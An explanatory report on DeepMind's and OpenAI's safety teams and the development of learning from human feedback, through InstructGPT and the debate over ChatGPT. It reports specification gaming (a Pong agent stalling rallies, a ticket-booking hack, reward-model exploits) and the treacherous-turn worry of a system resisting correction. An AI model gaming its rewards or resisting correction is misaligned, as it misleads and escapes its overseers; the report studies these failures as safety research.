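# What embedded safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI achieved, 2016–2023

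## Who were the safety teams, and how was influence from inside supposed to work?

From 2016 to 2023, DeepMind and OpenAI, two companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), each employed researchers and policy staff to make that technology safe. These groups are called embedded safety teams because their members work for the company whose systems they worry about. They had access to models and colleagues that outsiders lacked, but their employers also had products to ship. People who study AI risks still disagree about whether the arrangement helped.

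Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, according to Business Insider, and it became famous for programs that beat people at Go. OpenAI began in San Francisco at the end of 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. By July 2017, when its researcher Dario Amodei gave the interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), it had $1 billion available and about 55 staff. In 2020 it launched its first commercial product, access to its language models. Both companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the kinds of thinking people can do.

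### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers usually build a useful one in two steps. They first train it on a large amount of text from the internet, which makes it capable but not especially good at following instructions. They then adjust it on particular tasks using people's judgements of its answers. This second step often uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score called a reward, and changes to get higher rewards.

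The score only stands in for what the designers want. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people already hold. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Paul Christiano, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that an aligned system is one that is trying to do what you want it to do. By that definition, whether a system is aligned doesn't depend on how capable it is.

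Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more able, whatever its motive. Safety research is supposed to be separate, and Jan Leike, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, described his research problems as "orthogonal to capability". In practice the two overlap a good deal, since a model that follows instructions better is both safer and easier to sell. Amodei told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI down and that his safety work might even speed it up, though he thought the effect minor.

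### DeepMind's teams

DeepMind had a safety researcher before OpenAI existed. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with Patel, Legg recalled that DeepMind hired its first in about 2013, and that this person agreed to work on safety only part-time because giving up capabilities research might have hurt his career. The researcher had already published on AGI safety, so he wasn't reluctant because he doubted the problem. Legg also said that DeepMind "always had an AGI safety group", which is somewhat exaggerated unless Legg himself counts as the group in the early years.

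A larger group took shape around the turn of 2017, when Leike, Pedro Ortega and Victoria Krakovna joined. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival. Business Insider reported the hires but could not find out when DeepMind had formed the group. The date given here is an estimate based on Leike's career. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, reports that Leike spent four years at DeepMind before he moved to OpenAI in early 2021.

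DeepMind handled ethics separately from technical safety. DeepMind Ethics & Society employed ethicists and policy researchers. Its questions at launch included privacy, the economic impact of automation and the management of AI risk, according to IBTimes UK. The technical safety staff worked on what DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world* calls specification, robustness and assurance. Roughly, these mean giving a system the right goal, making it work reliably in unfamiliar conditions, and letting people check what it is doing.

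By May 2022 the technical side had two subteams, described in the recruitment post *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. The Alignment Team ran many small projects. A researcher could start one by persuading a manager that it would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) and finding enough willing collaborators. The Scalable Alignment Team picked fewer ideas and tried them on the strongest language models available, so it worked closely with the people who trained those models, as well as with Ethics & Society and a newer group, Strategy and Governance.

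In March 2023, Geoffrey Irving led Scalable Alignment, Rohin Shah led Alignment, and Allan Dafoe led Strategy and Governance, according to the talk slides posted as *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*. The slides carried a disclaimer that they gave the team's views and were not officially endorsed by DeepMind. So seven years into the period, the safety researchers had a plan for AGI, but it was not necessarily the company's plan.

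Headcounts are scarce. In 2024 the team answered a reader's question under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* by saying that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the team's boundaries. It also reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. These figures imply roughly 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022 and 22 to 36 at the end of 2023, assuming the boundaries did not change.

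### OpenAI's teams

Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016. He was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five ways machine-learning systems can cause harm their designers didn't intend. A year later, he told Wiblin, the safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. Including the third person, the team made up about one in twenty employees. They mostly did technical research, but also thought a little about how to get rival AI organisations to cooperate with one another and with policymakers.

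Several groups grew up around this core. Christiano was still "on the safety team" when Bergal (2019) interviewed him for *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, and he later ran a team that worked on aligning language models. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, led work on interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network compute. The policy team included Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Clark argued that people working in AI had begun to realise that it was "a political technology that has political effects".

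On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, by then its vice president of research, was leaving. Other safety and policy staff left around the same time, and Leike arrived from DeepMind within weeks or months.

Leike told Filan that his alignment team had two halves in 2022. "Practical alignment" worked on OpenAI's most capable models and spent much of its effort on GPT-4. "Scalable alignment" worked on problems that did not exist yet but would arise with more powerful systems. After ChatGPT became a big product, the practical half merged into the rest of the company, where Leike guessed that more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, were doing such work by mid-2023. The scalable half became Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI announced the team on July 5 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promising it computing power and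 setting a goal of solving the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. The team had about 20 people, and Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024.

In 2023, OpenAI's safety effort had about 20 people if one counts only research on future systems, and several times that if one includes everyone who worked on ChatGPT's behavior. Much of the disagreement about what these teams achieved arises because people have different groups in mind.

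### The case for working inside

The simplest argument for working inside a lab is access. Amodei chose OpenAI partly because he could think about safety alongside ongoing AI research. One of OpenAI's early projects was Universe, software that let AI systems play thousands of browser games, which he saw as a ready-made test bed for safety. A researcher could train a system on one racing game, move it to another and see how it failed. In *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, Amodei (2017) matched such demonstrations to problems from his paper. Danny Hernandez, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI, similarly called an AI lab the best place for his work because the experts he needed to question were there (Koehler, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*).

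This kind of access depends on what the company wants. By July 2017 OpenAI was playing down Universe for engineering reasons unrelated to safety. But the argument for working inside a company got stronger as models grew because, as Legg told Patel, DeepMind could take on bigger projects with bigger teams than many academic groups could.

The next hope was that the company would adopt safety methods by default. If a technique becomes part of the standard recipe for training a model, every user benefits and nobody has to campaign for it. Leike wanted Superalignment to judge itself partly by whether its techniques would help align GPT-5. He thought being at OpenAI made it much easier to work with the teams who would know.

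Leike himself acknowledged that safety methods can make a model perform worse, a loss that researchers call the "alignment tax". A company whose chatbot is better aligned but seems much less capable will struggle against its competitors. One would therefore expect companies to adopt the safety methods that barely reduce performance or that improve the product, and to be slower with the rest. Shah, who went on to head AGI safety at Google DeepMind, argued in an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025 that putting safety research into practice amid a company's competing constraints is a bigger challenge than working out what research to do.

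Insiders also hoped for a voice in decisions. Leike described to Filan a hypothetical case in which it would matter. A new model is probably aligned, but a few experts are still worried, and releasing it would earn a billion dollars a week. The company holds off for a week, and then another, while the experts run more tests. The results are inconclusive, and the pressure to release grows. Leike's remedy was to get much better at measuring alignment, so that the argument would never have to rest on a few people's unease. That seems right, but it leaves open who decides while the measurements are still poor, as they were throughout these years.

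Safety staff could also gain influence by building trust before the stakes rose, since colleagues are more likely to listen to a warning from someone they have worked with for years. DeepMind's safety staff worked at this. Krakovna led what the team called internal outreach, and a two-hour alignment workshop drew more than 100 people. In the alignment team's account of how AI might end in catastrophe, one step is that the relevant decision-makers fail to understand in time what is happening. On that view, explaining the problem to colleagues is itself safety work. Any benefit would come in a crisis that has not happened yet, so it is hard to say whether the effort worked.

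### The worry about credibility and speed

Critics of the arrangement argue that a respected safety team makes a company look responsible and helps it recruit idealistic people, but may not change what the company builds. When OpenAI was hiring for Preparedness, another team concerned with the dangers of AGI, a commenter under *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring* asked what would happen if the team concluded that OpenAI should stop its AGI research, and whether anyone in senior management would listen. If not, the commenter wrote, this could be "safety-washing", with the safety team "just along for the ride". This criticism is compatible with the view Legg gave Patel, that DeepMind's papers lent some credibility to AGI safety when even the term AGI was on the fringe.

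The charge about speed is that people who joined the industry to make AI safe ended up mostly making it more powerful. Patel put this to Legg, who agreed that DeepMind had accelerated capabilities but said that the field was much larger than one company and that many of the same advances would probably have come before long anyway. This may well be correct, but it also weakens the case for the safety teams, because the same reasoning applies to their discoveries.

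Self-deception is a less obvious problem. Leike, a leading advocate of working inside AI labs, told Filan that Superalignment was badly placed to audit OpenAI's models because it was not independent of OpenAI. He said people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe, and he wanted outside auditors to check his team's conclusions.

### Research, authority and releases

One can judge an embedded safety team by its research, its formal authority, and its effect on which models the company released and when. A team may do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it can publish excellent papers but have no say over a launch.

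Each measure should be compared with what would have happened without the team. For research, this means estimating whether someone else would have found the same thing, and how much later. Legg remarked that researchers about to publish often discover that another group has a very similar idea coming out, and Leike said that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic (the company Amodei later co-founded) were all working on similar alignment problems. If another group would have published the same result six months later, the team's contribution is the six-month head start, plus whatever the field did with it.

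Formal authority is the right to approve, delay or block something. It matters most when it changes a decision the company's leaders would otherwise have made, which is why the question about Preparedness was a good one. If a review board has always agreed with the chief executive, its record alone doesn't show whether it has any real power.

A safety team's influence is hardest to identify in release decisions. Companies delay models because of bugs, costs, legal concerns and fear of embarrassment, and a delay that looks like caution may have had any of these causes. Leike observed that if everyone agrees a system is not aligned enough to deploy, it will not get deployed, and in that case the safety team's objection may add very little. The team's influence shows in disputed cases, where some people wanted to launch but did not, launched later, or launched something more restricted.

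Companies also keep those cases private. Legg would not tell Patel much about how Google DeepMind was training its new models, and Amodei was unsure whether he could give Wiblin exact figures for OpenAI's budget back when it was a small nonprofit. If a researcher talks a manager out of a launch, or gives a warning that the manager ignores, there may be no public trace. The accounts that do become public tend to come from the companies, from employees speaking with their employer's reputation in mind, or from former employees, some of whom left unhappily. Papers are published, so the research record is much fuller than the record on releases, but this alone does not show that the teams' main influence was through research.

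## How did DeepMind and OpenAI teach models from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements, is the best-known research from either company's safety staff. Researchers from both companies published it together in June 2017, after testing it on simulated robots and old video games. OpenAI applied it to language models two years later and began using it in its commercial products in 2022.

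### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple definition would often reward something the programmer didn't want. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but that doesn't help much if the robot's body is nothing like a human's. It is easier to watch the robot and say whether it did well.

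These systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far too much for a person to score everything the robot does. So the researchers trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict people's judgments, and used it to do the scoring. They acknowledged that Riad Akrour and colleagues had taken the same basic approach in 2012 and 2014 on much simpler problems. The new part was getting it to work with modern neural networks on harder ones. Of the six authors, Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic worked at DeepMind, and Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI.

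Three processes ran at once during training. The agent (the system learning the task) acted in its environment and learned to get more of the reward that the reward model predicted. Software picked pairs of one-to-two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, called it a tie, or said they couldn't tell, in which case the software discarded the pair. The reward model adjusted to fit all the answers so far. The agent moved at random at the start, so the first clips people compared showed random movement.

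The mathematics is short. The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and adding these up gives a total for the clip. Call the totals R1 and R2. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model. Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other.

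Suppose R1 = 2 and R2 = 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and P is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. P depends only on the difference between R1 and R2, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same result. The overall level of the rewards is therefore arbitrary, and the researchers adjusted them to average zero.

The reward model also needs a measure of how wrong its predictions are. For this Christiano and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

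loss = −[m × log(P) + (1 − m) × log(1 − P)]

Here log is the natural logarithm, and m is 1 if the person chose clip 1, 0 if they chose clip 2, and one half for a tie. In the example, the loss is −log(0.73) = 0.31 if the person agrees with the prediction, −log(0.27) = 1.31 if they disagree, and 0.81, halfway between, for a tie. Training changes the network to reduce the total loss over all the comparisons. Each comparison pushes the two clips' rewards in proportion to the probability the model gave to the choice the person didn't make, so in the example a disagreement pushes them almost three times as hard as an agreement (0.73 against 0.27).

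People also make mistakes, and under the plain formula a single mistake can have too much influence. If R1 = 10 and R2 = 0, the formula gives clip 2 about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so one careless click on it produces a loss of 10. The researchers therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted chance of either answer at 5% or more, which limits the loss from a single click to about 3.

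### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

To check the method, the researchers mostly used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent. In the Atari games, they also blacked out the on-screen score. Contractors read a short description of each task and then compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. For comparison, the researchers also ran versions in which a program with access to the true reward made these comparisons perfectly.

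On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 perfect answers from a program instead of people, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, people taught the agent better than the program did. They had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

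Results on the seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent learned a good deal on most of them, though often less than with ordinary reinforcement learning. In Space Invaders and Breakout it never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the program made the comparisons instead of people. In Q\*bert the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons beat the standard version of the same learning algorithm. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely gets a reward from the game, but people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

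Small differences in these results don't mean much, because each human-feedback result came from a single training run, and on two of the robot tasks an author gave the feedback instead of the contractors. But the main finding was clear: the method needed little human labour, with people judging less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. For Atari, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which come to 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or about half a percent. Christiano and colleagues put the human labour for one game at about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for computing, so there was little left to gain from asking people fewer questions.

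The best-remembered demonstration is the backflip. Nobody had a reward function for it, and it isn't clear how to write one. With about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the researchers taught the one-legged robot to do backflips repeatedly and land upright each time. Another 800 taught a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 taught the Enduro agent to keep level with other cars. The researchers gave all of this feedback themselves and knew exactly what they wanted, so these results are weaker evidence about what ordinary users could teach.

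When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept rallies going forever. This failure mattered a lot for later work. It was an example of specification gaming, satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. The objective here was a reward model, which estimated what people wanted but captured only part of the goal, and the agent pursued that part. Collecting new comparisons as the agent improved helped, because people could then see the strange behaviour and mark it down.

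### Moving to language

Language was an obvious next step because the qualities people want in writing are hard to define mathematically. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Instead of comparing two clips, labellers read the start of a text and picked the best of four continuations. The formula extends to four options by dividing the exponential of one continuation's score by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores, which gives the predicted probability that a labeller picks that continuation.

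Training on human feedback worked with very little data for simple matters of style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. They also preferred its cheerful text 77% of the time over text from a model trained on automatic ratings of positivity.

Language needed an extra safeguard, however. The reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from. If the language model changes too much, it can find odd strings of words that score well and mean nothing. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

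R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability that the new model gives to that text, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the new model's output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so people usually call this the KL penalty. Suppose β is 0.1, the value they used for news summaries. If the new model makes a summary 1,000 times more likely than before, the penalty is 0.1 × log(1,000), or 0.69. The change is worth making only if the reward model scores that summary at least 0.69 higher than the alternatives.

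The strength of the penalty, β, greatly affects what the model writes. In theory, the best policy under this rule multiplies the original probability of each text by exp(r/β), where r is the text's score. If two summaries were equally likely at first and their scores differ by 0.1, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.01. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test of positive writing, the model produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

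Summaries were harder. The researchers used up to 60,000 human labels on news articles and Reddit posts, and the resulting models were what they called "smart copiers", which skipped greetings and other irrelevant openings and then mostly copied whole sentences. Labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked a program that copied the first three sentences even better. Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the smart copiers' summaries were accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries.

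But the labellers also seemed to favour copied sentences because they could quickly check whether a sentence came from the article. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers and the labellers picked the same summary less than half the time. So the model may have learned what labellers could check easily, which wasn't quite what the researchers meant by a good summary.

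In one accident, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards whatever labellers disliked. The error also flipped the penalty, which kept the text fluent. Labellers were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a training run that was going wrong, as workers on a Toyota production line can.

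OpenAI's next attempt, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), fixed most of the problems with the labellers. The team, led by Christiano, collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the labellers carefully, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

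The team gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train models from the same family as GPT-3. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary to the poster's own 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries was preferred 43% of the time. Some of the improvement came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. After the team corrected for this, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries about 65% of the time. That model's summaries of news articles were also almost as good as the human-written reference summaries, although it had received feedback only on Reddit posts.

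Stiennon and colleagues kept the KL penalty to stop the model from settling on one kind of output and to keep its text close to what the reward model had seen in training. They also said that longer-term worries about misaligned AI partly motivated the work. A made-up fact in a summary does little damage and is easy to spot, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

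### InstructGPT

OpenAI's customers used GPT-3 through the company's application programming interface (API), and they wanted it to do many different tasks, whereas a summariser does only one. GPT-3 was bad at following instructions because it predicts what would come next on a web page, so it might respond to a question by writing more questions.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out to fix this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Leike and Ryan Lowe led the project within OpenAI's alignment team. Christiano and Askell contributed but had left the company by the time the paper appeared. About 40 contractors provided the human judgements. OpenAI chose them partly for how well they spotted harmful or sensitive text.

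Training had three steps:

1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts, most of which the labellers had written themselves.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, so the reward model had many more comparisons than prompts to learn from.
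3. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise the reward model's score, minus a KL penalty. This step needed no new human labels.

The team called the result InstructGPT and trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. For the largest version, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

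The training made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To reduce this loss, known as an alignment tax, the team mixed some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. That recovered most of the loss, and labellers liked the answers just as much. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well.

The main result was that labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Some of that gap was due to GPT-3 being awkward to use. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written introduction designed to make it follow instructions, the figure fell to 71%.

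This means that, on the sort of requests OpenAI's customers made, doing what the person asked mattered more than the model's size. It doesn't mean that the small model knew more or could solve harder problems. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT also beat versions of GPT-3 trained on two large collections of academic language tasks, winning 78% and 79% of the comparisons. Those collections contained mostly questions with answers that are easy to mark, while more than half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

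The InstructGPT paper is inconsistent about how much truthfulness improved. Its introduction says InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods. The results section calls the improvement on TruthfulQA "small but significant", and the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues thank two outside researchers for pointing out that automatic scoring had overstated the gains, so the larger claim may be left over from an earlier draft. Better evidence comes from tasks such as summarising, where the model should use only the text it is given. On these tasks, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

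InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT showed no improvement on two tests of social bias.

This makes sense because labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The team had not trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and described its tendency to follow them as perhaps its greatest limitation. InstructGPT was therefore better aligned with its user, which benefits other people only if the user has good intentions.

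Labellers' preferences also affected the model in smaller ways. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and offered several theories.

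A company using RLHF has to decide whose preferences to put into the model. Nineteen of InstructGPT's labellers answered a survey about themselves, and the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labellers' instructions, and the prompts came from customers on a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim to have aligned the model with human values in general.

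### From the laboratory to ChatGPT

On January 27, 2022, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that the InstructGPT models, which the alignment team had helped to make, were now the default in OpenAI's API. OpenAI called this the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

Leike illustrated the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT to a reporter with a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting text from a pattern on the web. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back so everyone could see. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) also reported that InstructGPT was "far from fully aligned".

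Test versions of the models had been available for more than a year by then, but the earliest had learned only from demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. Customers' prompts to those early models became much of the data for the full method. The product therefore helped the safety researchers too, by giving them a large supply of real requests that they could not have invented themselves. In this case, working inside a company clearly had one of the advantages people claim for it.

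The same techniques later became a core part of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022, and of GPT-4, according to the programming tutorial site freeCodeCamp. DeepMind also used human feedback in its 2022 chatbot, Sparrow. At OpenAI, the work soon expanded beyond the safety team. As safety researchers had hoped, the method became a normal part of building products, partly because customers liked the results. Whether this made AI safer overall is disputed.

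In 2025 and 2026, developers typically still train a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then to produce answers that people prefer. AI models now make many of the judgements that contractors used to make. Developers also use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and that part of the training needs no model of human preferences.

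## Did human feedback make AI safer or speed up the race?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a web app at the end of November 2022. By some estimates it had 100 million users in January, which would make it the fastest-growing internet service ever, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). Safety researchers had developed RLHF, one of the main techniques behind ChatGPT, and some people who worried about AI now thought those researchers had increased the danger.

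In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He published the post on January 25, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. Critics replied in the comments, and one tried to estimate the harm in dollars.

### Christiano's defence

Since 2015 Christiano had thought that the simplest plausible alignment plans were all roughly the same. People judge what a model does, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and training pushes the model towards what they judge to be good. He expected the basic version to have problems eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a capable system might behave well only until it was strong enough to resist correction. Researchers call this second problem a treacherous turn.

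Christiano built the basic version anyway, partly because most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, and so had no interest in the method's deeper problems. More ambitious proposals also use the same parts. In debate, for example, AI systems argue with one another and a person judges the winner, which still requires a way to train on that person's verdicts. Christiano added that building real systems teaches skills that would help even if the eventual solution looked very different.

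He responded to the charge of speeding up AI mainly by arguing that others would have done the same work. RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at first, and they would have had more reason to develop it themselves as it became more profitable. He also thought safety researchers were too small a part of the field to account for much of its progress. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days and put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten.

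Christiano also doubted that holding RLHF back would have helped. He argued that if models stay awkward to use, people underestimate them for longer, and spending then rises more abruptly once they realize what the models can do. He would rather the first AI systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a lower starting cost leaves room for a sudden jump. The argument is plausible, but he didn't calculate how much of the benefit of a delay this effect would cancel.

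### The case against

The main critic in the comments argued that RLHF was more or less the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Earlier chatbots had been hard to sell because they said offensive or embarrassing things, and human feedback gave companies finer control over what a model said. In the critic's view, RLHF removed that obstacle, ChatGPT became a hit, and Google and Microsoft began to race each other.

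The critic also pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. If the method was obviously coming, it is a little odd that nobody else had hurried to build it. The critic put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years, which strengthens the point.

ChatGPT also differed from earlier models in ways other than RLHF. It ran on GPT-3.5, a newer model that was good at both language and code. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel in 2024 that this model had finished training at the beginning of 2022. ChatGPT was also free, easy to find, and trained for conversation. Christiano thought these things mattered much more than RLHF, and that most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

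### The $10 billion guess

The critic guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. This was meant to cover the whole industry, including spending inside Google, and so was separate from the $10 billion deal between OpenAI and Microsoft. When Christiano objected, the critic gave a rough calculation:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 might be $200 billion to $500 billion.
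2. Investment might vary by about half from year to year, or $100 billion to $250 billion.
3. About half of that variation might depend on which products take off, which leaves $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. For ChatGPT to account for $10 billion, it would need to explain between 8% and 20% of what is left.

In the last step, the critic worked backwards from $10 billion to the share ChatGPT would need to produce it, then judged that share believable. This checks the original guess but adds no new evidence for it. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be at least $5 billion.

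The starting total is also doubtful. Another commenter calculated that $50 billion at each of four big technology companies would pay for about 55,000 people per company, even with twice as much spent on equipment as on staff. Those companies employed only about 100,000 to 200,000 people each. The commenter guessed that the major companies would together invest closer to $50 billion. If ChatGPT adds 2% to 5% to that total, as in the critic's calculation, the increase is only $1 billion to $2.5 billion, excluding start-ups.

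Some of this money would have arrived anyway. Christiano expected the public to catch on by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, so he preferred to ask how much of the money had come early, and how early. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. His argument is a good defence of the decision to release ChatGPT but a weaker defence of RLHF, because OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4.

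Once Christiano understood that the $10 billion was a share of the whole industry's spending, he said he would probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%. The two then compared guesses about time.

| Who guessed | Cause | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks |
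| The critic | The investment and competition that followed ChatGPT | Eight to sixteen weeks |

The critic's estimate is higher partly because the critic thought money drawn in by ChatGPT was perhaps three to five times as likely as most AI spending to go directly towards AGI. The critic also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT made competition much worse. None of these figures comes from a testable model, but the two estimates differ by only a few months, which is striking given how sharply the two people disagreed.

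The critic's more serious worry was about who would be racing, which a figure in weeks doesn't measure. The critic thought Google and Microsoft as a whole would be less careful than the smaller AGI labs, and that governments would find it harder to regulate AI once both companies had committed to it. Another commenter expected regulation to become easier, since large companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

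### How close were the substitutes?

OpenAI might have reached a similar product by another method, most obviously supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers written by people. InstructGPT's training began with this step, and Ouyang and colleagues tested the model before and after the reinforcement learning that followed. Labellers preferred the supervised model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. But they preferred the finished InstructGPT to the supervised model about 73% of the time.

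Imitation and reinforcement learning both took little computing compared with training GPT-3, and imitation took less than a tenth as much as reinforcement learning. Any company that could afford to train GPT-3 could have afforded either method, so competitors mainly lacked the know-how and the labelled data.

Christiano wrote that imitation "works nearly as well", which is hard to reconcile with the 73%. He based this on comparisons he had seen between two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which learned by imitation, and text-davinci-003, which learned by RLHF. The comparisons suggested a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues.

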